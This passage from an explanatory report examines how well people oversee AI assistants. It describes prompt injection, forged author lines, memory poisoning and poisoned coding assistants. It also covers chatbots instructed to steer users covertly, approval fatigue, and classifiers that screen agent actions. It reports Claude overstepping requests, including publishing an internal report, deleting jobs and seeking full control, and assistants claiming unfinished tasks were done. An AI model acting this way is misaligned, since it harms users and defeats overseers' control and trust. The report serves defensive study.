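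An older experiment with professional programmers found no advantage for experts either. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. A poisoned model behaves normally except on certain subjects, where it gives the attacker's bad advice. The study included 30 developers with an average of ten years' experience, 12 of whom worked in security. Ten had a poisoned assistant that wrote code from a description, ten had a poisoned one that suggested how to complete a line, and ten had no assistant. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up the network address of a website. Nobody told them that the assistants were poisoned.

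The table shows how many developers wrote insecure code and, in brackets, how many used the planted suggestion. One developer without an assistant failed to finish the encryption task.

| Part of the work | Assistant that writes code | Assistant that completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Encryption method | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
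| Database query | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Address lookup | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The database query result in the first column is weak evidence that the assistant did harm. Nine of the ten developers who used the code-writing assistant accepted its insecure query, but nine of the ten who worked alone made a mistake of the same kind. The assistant does seem to have made things much worse for the encryption method and the address lookup.

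Even there, the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the poisoning, because no group used an unmodified assistant. Later work suggests that an unmodified one would not have made the code safe. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared 44 professional developers working with and without GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant that was not tampered with for the study. No participant produced a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. The researchers told participants that they would evaluate security, but only a few considered it while using Copilot.

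In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the difference between developers with and without an assistant lay largely in where they got their code. Those without one were not especially vigilant. Four of them copied from the same web page, which happened to contain a secure example of encryption, and others used a method that the official documentation recommended. One developer who had the code-writing assistant set it aside for one task because she thought starting with it would keep her from considering other solutions, and she wrote secure code for that task.

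None of the eight security specialists who had an assistant produced a secure encryption key. Most of them knew about the kinds of weakness involved, and some even guessed that the study was about security, but they said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Eight people are too few to show that specialists do worse, and Oh and colleagues advise caution because the specialists' backgrounds varied. But their explanation seems plausible, and deadlines may keep specialists from making much use of what they know. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observation of their work, found that people who code with AI assistants tend to address security late, when it has to compete with deadlines.

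Attackers have gained easier methods since 2023. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) explains that prompt injection can now lead a coding assistant to take harmful actions on the developer's computer. The developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment could have rejected the bad code before anyone ran it, but a developer whose assistant has already run a harmful command may find only harmless code to review.

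### An assistant with something to sell

The company that runs an assistant can also give it a hidden aim. Even though no outsider has compromised the assistant, the user faces the same problem, because she doesn't know whose interests its recommendation serves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 2,012 Americans who read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five recent language models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote.

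| How the book was promoted | Chose a promoted book | Identified promoted books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

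The last column is the average share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, so the figure reflects both noticing bias and identifying the favoured books. Most failures came from not noticing. Only 22.3 per cent of people reported any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6 per cent when it also hid the attempt. Of the books these people named, 80 and 68 per cent respectively had been promoted. Picking out a favoured book is easier than explaining an attack, which may be why Li and colleagues' participants did so much worse after noticing something.

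Salvi and colleagues' experiment also gives a rough estimate of how often people suspect bias when a chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. The figures imply that about 10 per cent of the group given neutral descriptions reported bias. Treating this as a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. The comparison is imperfect because the neutral chatbot still showed the promoted books first, but it suggests that many of the 14.6 per cent who suspected the chatbot with hidden persuasion would also have suspected one that wasn't trying to persuade them.

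Hiding the attempt made the chatbot less persuasive. The secretive chatbot got 41 per cent of people to choose a promoted book, compared with 61 per cent for the one that could persuade as it liked. The secretive chatbot's result was still 14 percentage points higher than with neutral descriptions. A shop with a million customers would probably accept the lower success rate, but it may be too low for an attacker who wants a particular person to pay a particular invoice.

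Telling people about the promotion, through a warning beforehand and visible labels, had surprisingly little effect. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may not have minded the promotion. A person can knowingly choose a sponsored book because it sounds good, and may not think of open advertising as bias when answering a questionnaire.

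It is also unclear how much the steering harmed participants. For each request, the chatbot promoted a random choice from the five best-matching books, so the promoted book was probably about as suitable as the others. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book in every group. After they learned about the promotion, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, so perhaps one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The bookkeeper would lose more if a steered assistant chose her firm's insurance, but we can't tell from an experiment on cheap e-books whether she would also check more carefully for steering.

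Participants had to judge from the conversation alone, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Checking facts might not have helped much, since the chatbots seldom made outright false claims. The best predictor of whether someone chose a promoted book was how the chatbot presented the competing books, which it qualified with caveats or described in a few flat words. The researchers didn't vary these techniques separately, so they can't be sure which ones worked. But a user who looked only at the praise for the promoted book would have missed much of the steering. To notice it, the user would have had to compare how the chatbot treated each option, or ask it to argue for one it had passed over.

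*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a kind of steering that gives users even less evidence of manipulation. In a simulation without human participants, a shopping assistant asks the shopper about a feature on which the sponsor's product does well, but never about another that matters more to her. She answers truthfully, and the system that makes the recommendation follows her answers without knowing who the sponsor is. The recommendation is therefore consistent with everything she told the assistant.

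## What deployed products ask of users and what users do

Companies that sell AI assistants don't expect their software to stop every manipulation, so they ask users to catch some. A user may have to approve an action, watch the assistant work, restrict what it can reach or check the result. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published records of how users of its own products do some of these tasks. The records cover far more people than any experiment, but most are programmers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusions.

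### The jobs that users get

ChatGPT's agent asks for confirmation before steps such as buying something or sending an email. In guidance from November 2025, OpenAI tells users to check that the action looks right and that any information it shares is appropriate. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, a feature called Watch Mode pauses the agent if the user leaves the browser tab. OpenAI compares staying on the tab to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

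A tab can be active without anyone looking at it. Watch Mode also removes much of the reason for delegating a task, and it requires the kind of steady watching that Mackworth's volunteers did badly. OpenAI's other advice takes less attention to follow. Users can keep the agent logged out of their accounts when it only has to look things up. They can also give it a specific task, since telling it to review their email and "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. These choices limit the damage even if the user never notices an attack.

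Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude in Chrome, has a manual mode in which it pauses before each action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says the side panel defaults to automatic approval, in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when it judges that something needs the user's approval. The same page advises people to start with sites they trust, and to stop the task at once if Claude brings up unrelated topics, opens unexpected sites or asks for sensitive information. A clumsy attack might well produce those signs, but the attacks that inflated a travel fare or leaked an inbox produced none of them.

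Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists steps that users must do themselves, including finalising payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. A bookkeeper who completes a payment on the bank's own page at least sees the payee and the amount, but an attacker may still have planted the account number. The page also warns that the assistant may buy something without permission, put the wrong quantity in the basket or report a task as finished when it isn't, so users have to check the outcome as well as the steps. Google treats user confirmation as one of several defences. Another is a separate model that vets the assistant's actions and isn't shown the untrusted web content.

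### What a confirmation prompt shows

A confirmation prompt helps only if the user can tell from it, or from other readily available information, whether the action is safe. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported that Claude in Chrome's prompt for approving a click shows only that Claude will click an element, not which one or why.

A longer explanation would not necessarily help. The Hacker News was describing agent data injection, an attack that falsifies facts the assistant relies on without changing its task. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to apply a fix posted in an online discussion by the project's maintainer, the person in charge of it. An attacker adds a comment and forges the author line so that the maintainer appears to have written it. Misled by the forged line, the assistant proposes the attacker's command and explains that it is the maintainer's fix. To catch this,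 the developer would have to open the discussion and check who posted the comment.

Researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft tested such attacks on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attacks on structured data, such as the author field of a comment, worked 31 to 43 per cent of the time. The models were a generation or more behind the newest ones, and nobody had publicly reported a real case. OpenAI's Atlas browser gives each element on a page a random label that an attacker can't guess. This protected it from the version that swaps one button for another, without relying on the user to notice anything.

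Even an accurate approval prompt can leave out what a user needs to know to judge whether a command is safe. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives the example of "npm run build", a command programmers routinely use to assemble a program. It runs instructions from a project file that the assistant may have just edited, so the same command can be safe one time and dangerous the next. The post also reports on a browser game in which people decided whether to approve an assistant's commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, they approved about a third of the dangerous ones. Because players had nothing at stake, the game is weak evidence of how often people approve dangerous commands at work.

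Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the human approver. The classifier is a second model that allows or blocks each action proposed by Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It sees the user's messages and the proposed commands. It doesn't see the assistant's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the assistant has read, which might contain an attack. When Anthropic let it see both, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. Human approvers usually see the explanation along with the request. It isn't known whether they too would judge better without it, but the programmers who grew more confident when a description was incomplete give some reason to think so.

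OpenAI described a more useful prompt in a March 2026 article on its safeguard against leaks. The prompt can show the user the exact information that ChatGPT is about to send out. A bookkeeper who sees a customer list there has evidence that something is wrong. For a changed bank account, an equivalent prompt would show the new number beside the one she used last time, since she could learn almost nothing from the new number alone.

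### What a high approval rate means

For a long time, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic reported 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

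The high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped checking requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only that one approves 99.9 per cent, and someone who never reads them approves 100 per cent. Actual users reject more, 3 per cent, presumably because they also turn down harmless actions they don't want. Anthropic contrasts this with the 39 per cent of plans that users reject when Claude Code proposes how to do a job. That shows users don't agree to everything, but people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure their alertness to danger.

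To show that users are careless, a company would need to measure how often they approve requests it knows are dangerous and how often they reject comparable harmless ones. It could do this by inserting imitation threats into their ordinary work, as Evans's group did with known cancers in a breast-screening practice. Recording how long users look at each request and whether they open the details would also help, since someone may read a dangerous command carefully and still misjudge it.

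Anthropic has measured the first of these figures, though in a staged setting. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached that point may have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster, but the decline is what one would expect from the older research on vigilance.

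There is no matching figure for harmless requests. If the testers rejected 3 per cent of those, as ordinary users do, their sensitivity would be

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8.

By the same calculation, it would be only about 0.2 after 50 requests. These numbers are rough because they combine two groups of people, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People may look harder at a command that could delete their own files. Still, a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous should have been among the easier things to catch.

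Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked, a difference too large to put down to chance. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, so a person who clicks through prompts adds very little protection beyond auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the 11 per cent of commands that auto mode would also have let through.

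Real cases are harder than staged ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped, while blocking 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history. Users can reduce this risk a little by saying precisely what they want.

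Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review any action by Claude that changes an important live system. Its experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured habitual clicking, not deliberate review of one important step. It also didn't test prompt injection, which may not produce a command that looks dangerous.

Many users had stopped approving each step. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, often rules broad enough to allow almost any command. In all, 62 per cent had at some point switched approval requests off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests off. The 97 per cent describes only the requests that remained. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those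 with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Claude Code now returns to manual approval only when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users will see fewer approval requests, and a larger share of them will deserve attention.

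### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by Claude), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

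In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Others had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Suspicion of an attack is not among the common reasons, though Claude itself sorted the interruptions and may have put a few suspicious users in other groups. People seem to interrupt mostly to get the work done properly, which gives them no reason to interrupt an assistant that does the work well while copying files to a stranger.

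Part of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who they are. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that often may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Users may also intervene less because the assistant has improved. Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

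Anthropic also studied about a million actions by assistants that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes are harder to see. Claude estimated, from limited context, that only 0.8 per cent of all actions were irreversible. If an assistant asked for approval of those alone, its user would get about one request per 125 actions, few enough that she might still read them. The share would be higher for an assistant that handles mail, since a sent email can't be taken back.

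### How developers oversee their agents

Usage records can't show what people think they are checking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this. All of them used coding agents regularly, and 12 worked at one large technology company. The interviews were in July and August 2025, so the agents discussed were a year older than those in Anthropic's August figures.

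The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, though some just used the default settings. They also worked out a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. One reason may be that small jobs finish quickly, and another is that intervening didn't help much. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so she had to stop it, rewrite her request and start again.

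Most of what they said about oversight concerned the review of finished work. That was tiring too, because they had not written the code and had to review it all again after each correction. One developer read and approved every line, since colleagues relied on him to know what the code did. Others took shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, on the assumption that it had followed the plan.
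- They accepted code that passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as sensible ways to cope with more material than anyone could read. They often are for ordinary mistakes, but each can miss an attack. The developer approves the plan before the agent opens the web page or file that contains the attack, so even careful review of the plan can't reveal it. Tests check that the program does what it should, but a program can pass them all and still send data elsewhere. The summary that the developer skims is written by the agent, which the attacker may have misled.

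Another developer gave two different agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing answers can expose a mistake that only one agent makes, but it may not expose a planted falsehood that both have read.

These developers were experienced and worked in well-funded companies, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect others to have more trouble. The interviews describe what the developers said they did but don't show how many errors they caught.

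### When the harm comes a month later

All of this oversight happens around the time the assistant acts, but an attacker can alter the assistant's memory weeks before the change causes harm. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. In it, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page claims that ABC Travel Support is the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, an airline cancels the user's flight, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

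A confirmation prompt at that stage would not help much, because the assistant is only giving advice and the user makes the call herself. Nothing she has read that day is malicious. She could check the airline's website for the right number, but she has no particular reason to doubt the one she has.

The false fact was easiest to catch when the assistant stored it. Forcepoint proposes that an assistant should record where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the assistant should hold the new one until the user decides. In the earlier example of the supplier's bank details, the assistant would then ask the bookkeeper in March, while the message that prompted the question was still recent, and the bookkeeper could ring the supplier.

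Nobody knows how often this happens outside laboratories. TechRadar reports that one attack put false records into assistants' memories in more than 95 per cent of attempts, and then changed their behaviour in more than 70 per cent. The researchers tested small models that are now out of date, and a later study pointed out that the conditions were idealised.

TechRadar advises users to occasionally open the memory settings and read the entries. This takes a few minutes and may reveal an entry that the user never supplied. But a false entry can look ordinary, so users have to ask where each important entry came from as well as whether it sounds right.

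### Who noticed in known cases

The known cases from 2025 and 2026 include real incidents and tests. The Hacker News mentions two of the demonstrations, EchoLeak and an attack through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anthropic reports the planted command and three incidents among its own staff.

| Case | Outside manipulator? | Who noticed | From what sign | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
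| A public GitHub post could make an agent leak private code (May 2025) | Yes, in a demonstration | The security company Invariant Labs | Its own test | During the test |
| EchoLeak: one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal files (June 2025) | Yes, in a demonstration | The security company Aim Security | Its own research | Before any reported abuse |
| An email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research leak an inbox (2025) | Yes, in a demonstration | The security company Radware | Its own research | Reported on 18 June, fixed in early August |
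| Invoice email that told an assistant to add a fake payment task (reported 2026) | Yes, in a real email | The security company Barracuda | Hidden text in the email | Unknown |
| Forged authors and button labels (July 2026) | Yes, in a demonstration | University and company researchers | Their own tests | Before any reported abuse |
| Dangerous command in a permission request (reported August 2026) | No, the study's organisers planted it | 143 of 1,053 testers | The text of the command | Before approval |
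| Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site (reported August 2026) | No | Auto mode | The destination | Before publication |
| Claude tried to stop processes in about 2,000 places and delete running jobs (reported August 2026) | No | Auto mode | The destructive commands | Before they ran |
| Claude chose a role with full control when asked for read-only access (reported August 2026) | No | Auto mode | The mismatch with the request | Before the grant |

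Specialists discovered the cases that involved an outside manipulator, usually because they had built the attack themselves. They didn't have to become suspicious during ordinary work, so how long they took to notice means little. In EchoLeak, the leak didn't require the user to click on anything.

Staff sometimes catch an assistant that oversteps. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases, some of which came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Others were discovered only afterwards. Anthropic's log of past incidents also includes deleted code branches and an engineer's access token that Claude uploaded to an internal computing cluster.

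We can't calculate a detection rate from the table, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. It also over-represents attacks that security companies want to publish and successes that Anthropic wants to report. A theft from a small firm's inbox may never appear on any such list, even if the bookkeeper later finds out that something went wrong.

### What European law asks, and of whom

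EU law makes organisations responsible for ensuring that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, a class that includes software for screening job applicants. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An assistant that only summarises a bookkeeper's inbox would probably not count as high-risk.

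The 2024 version of Article 4 was broader, requiring providers and deployers of any AI system to do what they could to ensure their staff knew enough about AI for their work with it. The bookkeeper's employer therefore had a duty to her, but she had none under either article. People who used an assistant privately had no employer to train them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so organisations that have to comply need the amended wording and dates.

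Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty of oversight to clash with the shortcuts that developers take to keep up with their agents. Training staff to resist automation bias may ease that conflict a little, but it will not help much if the approval prompt doesn't show which button the assistant is about to click.

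## Trials of training

Employers already train staff to notice phishing emails, and researchers have tested this training on tens of thousands of people. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial for users of compromised AI assistants. The best guides to what training could do for these users are the phishing trials and smaller experiments on automation, airport screening, fake news and AI advice.

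### Phishing lessons at work

Many organisations send their employees imitation phishing emails. An employee who clicks on the link sees a page that explains the mistake and gives advice. This method, called embedded training, is based on the idea that people learn best straight after an error.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health care provider. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups and sent each person one imitation phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw only an ordinary error page. People in the other four groups who clicked got either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

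Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with about 12 per cent of the trained groups. Ho and colleagues put the difference at 1.7 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy, and training made no clear difference to how many clicked on the holiday message.

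An employer who sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would therefore see clicks fall from 31 to 2 per cent even if nobody had learned anything. Only a comparison with untrained people can rule this out. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an early trial at a South African institution with 25,579 email users, in which 976 people who reacted insecurely in the first week did not do so in the second. This change may not reflect learning, because many people who click on one email would ignore the next one anyway.

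The effect at the health provider was small, probably in part because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of them. Embedded training also reaches only those who click, typically about one employee in ten each month. But 56 per cent of the staff clicked at least once in eight months, so most of the people who needed the lesson in a given month had not yet received it.

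People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had left one unfinished. Those who completed the pages of text did no better, and their odds of clicking rose with each additional page. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the exercises taught something, because if careful people had simply been more likely to finish their training, finishing the text should have predicted fewer clicks too. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. People had to answer every question to finish an exercise but only had to press a button at the bottom to finish a page, so those who finished the exercises may have been more careful to begin with.

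The organisation also required its staff to take an online security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it nearly a year before. Because nearly everyone had taken the course at some time, this comparison can't show how untrained people would have done. But earlier studies found that what people learn in such courses fades within months, so if this one had helped, employees who had taken it recently should have clicked less often.

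In an earlier trial, embedded training seems to have made people slightly more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight imitation phishing emails over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for one. This half entered a password or took a similarly dangerous step in response to 4.6 per cent of the emails (2,730 times), compared with 3.7 per cent (2,155 times) for the other half.

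A survey afterwards suggested a reason. Of those who remembered the training page, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this is weak evidence at best. Some participants in the compromised-assistant experiment similarly took warnings as a reason to trust AI more.

A smaller follow-up by the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that embedded training helped a little. But according to Ho and colleagues, people did just as well when they received only an email warning of consequences for falling for another test. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

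None of these click rates can show whether training made people better at telling fake emails from genuine ones, because they cover only the fake ones. An employee who stopped clicking on links altogether would have a perfect record, but might miss links she needed for her work.

A warning at the top of the email helped far more than the training page did. In Lain and colleagues' trial, people took a dangerous step with 7.6 per cent of the emails that had no warning, 2.5 per cent of those with a short warning and 2.3 per cent of those with a warning that listed reasons for suspicion. But the company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also flag harmless emails, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

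The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 68 per cent of their reports were accurate, and they kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. Those who heard that they had correctly reported a bad email reported more afterwards. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. A workforce can therefore detect an attack quickly even if most employees miss it. This doesn't help a firm with one bookkeeper, or a large firm if the attacker plants a different message for each employee's assistant.

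### How long a lesson lasts

A state surveying office in Germany required its staff to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Instructors showed emails one at a time, asked the audience whether each was phishing, and had someone justify the answer. They also corrected common misconceptions, such as the belief that a long web address is a sign of phishing.

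*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) tested separate groups of volunteers before the tutorial and at intervals after it. Each person judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing, and the researchers calculated d′ from these judgements. The last column of the table gives the share of phishing emails that someone with each d′ would catch while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of genuine ones.

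| When tested | People | Average d′ | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | 30% |
| Straight after it | 35 | 2.13 | 69% |
| Four months later | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| Six months later, just after a video reminder | 35 | 1.80 | 56% |

The tutorial nearly doubled average sensitivity without a significant change in the criterion, so people had become better at telling the two kinds of email apart. Learning about harmless oddities, such as long addresses, may have contributed. Such knowledge would be the most useful kind for the bookkeeper, since nearly all her suspicions are false alarms.

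About half of the gain was left after four months. At six months, trained staff no longer did significantly better than the group tested before the tutorial, and Reinheimer and colleagues recommend a reminder at that point. The six-month cut-off is approximate because that group had only 37 people. A remaining gain of 0.4 in d′ would probably not have been statistically significant, while the four-month gain of 0.49 barely was.

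The researchers gave other groups a reminder at six months and tested them immediately afterwards. A video, the full text and a pair of interactive example emails each raised sensitivity clearly above its level before the tutorial, but a shortened text did not. The full text and the interactive emails also shifted the criterion. The usual reading of this shift is that people had become more willing to call any email phishing.

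Six months after the reminders, people who had seen any of the three longer ones still did better than untrained staff, but the groups tested at that point had only 12 to 17 people each. The paper recommends the video and the interactive emails over the text, although it found no significant difference between the three.

Reinheimer and colleagues' volunteers knew they were looking for phishing, and the screenshots already showed where each link led. At work, people have to think to check a link. This difference may explain much of the gap between the volunteers' results and those from the health provider.

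A 2024 meta-analysis by researchers at Leiden University found a similar gap across 69 studies of security training. Training improved results by 0.75 standard deviations on average, and by 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other presumed predictors of behaviour. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers say behaviour itself changed only minimally.

Laboratory volunteers have also agreed to be trained. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas half of the health workers left within seconds. Researchers often test volunteers soon after training, before they have had time to forget it. A volunteer also loses nothing by calling an email suspicious, while an employee who does so has to delay work she wants to finish.

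The kind of training may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a trial with 355 students and staff at a university. Some received extra training in rules for spotting phishing. Others received mindfulness training, in which they learned to pause and consider what a message was asking for. Ten days later, an imitation phishing email asked for their university login details. The mindfulness group was less likely to fall for it than the rules group or an untrained group.

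Rules about spelling and web addresses are of little use to someone reading an AI assistant's fluent summary, but pausing before approving a payment still makes sense. The trial gives some support for teaching that habit. It doesn't show whether the habit lasts beyond ten days, or whether people who learn it also turn down genuine requests more often.

### Practising on a machine that fails

Users of AI assistants have to learn when to distrust a tool that they chose and that usually works. This is closer to the problem that automation researchers have studied than to phishing training, which teaches people to distrust strangers.

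In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check each diagnosis against other readings before acting on it. Everyone knew the aid could be wrong, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked more of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of them.

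The result supports letting people experience failures in addition to warning them. However, it is about how much people checked, and earlier research had shown that people can look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Participants who followed a false diagnosis had generally checked less than the others, but with only 24 people, the experiment was too small to show whether the training reduced the number who followed one.

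*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) used a flight simulation to test a lesson about automation bias and the errors it causes. People who had taken the lesson were less likely than others to follow a wrong instruction from the automated aid, but just as likely to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report.

This difference makes sense, because people have nothing on the screen to question when the assistant leaves something out. The bookkeeper could learn to question a payment task that appears in her summary, but the same lesson would probably do little to make her wonder whether the assistant had left out a message or sent one without telling her.

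Airports train screeners during ordinary work with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, she sees a message that the threat was fictional. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message that she missed it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and they get feedback on their misses that they might never get after missing a real threat.

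*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) suggests how training could help. In the laboratory, the researchers tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most of them failed. Short bursts of practice worked when targets were common and people received full feedback. People then remained willing to report targets when they returned to searching for rare ones without feedback.

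The bursts worked by undoing the shift in criterion that rarity had caused. More suspicion helps in such cases. It would also help a user who has seen so many harmless approval requests that she no longer considers rejecting one, if the possible loss is large enough to justify the extra false alarms.

Practising on inserted threats may not prepare people for new ones. In *Specific-Token Effects in Screening Tasks* (2005), the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues had volunteers search complex images for several kinds of target. The volunteers became good at finding examples they had seen repeatedly, but did markedly worse on new examples of the same kinds. Someone who has practised on ten prompt injections may similarly have learned to recognise only those ten. Testing whether she has learned more would require attacks that were not in the training.

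### More suspicion without more skill

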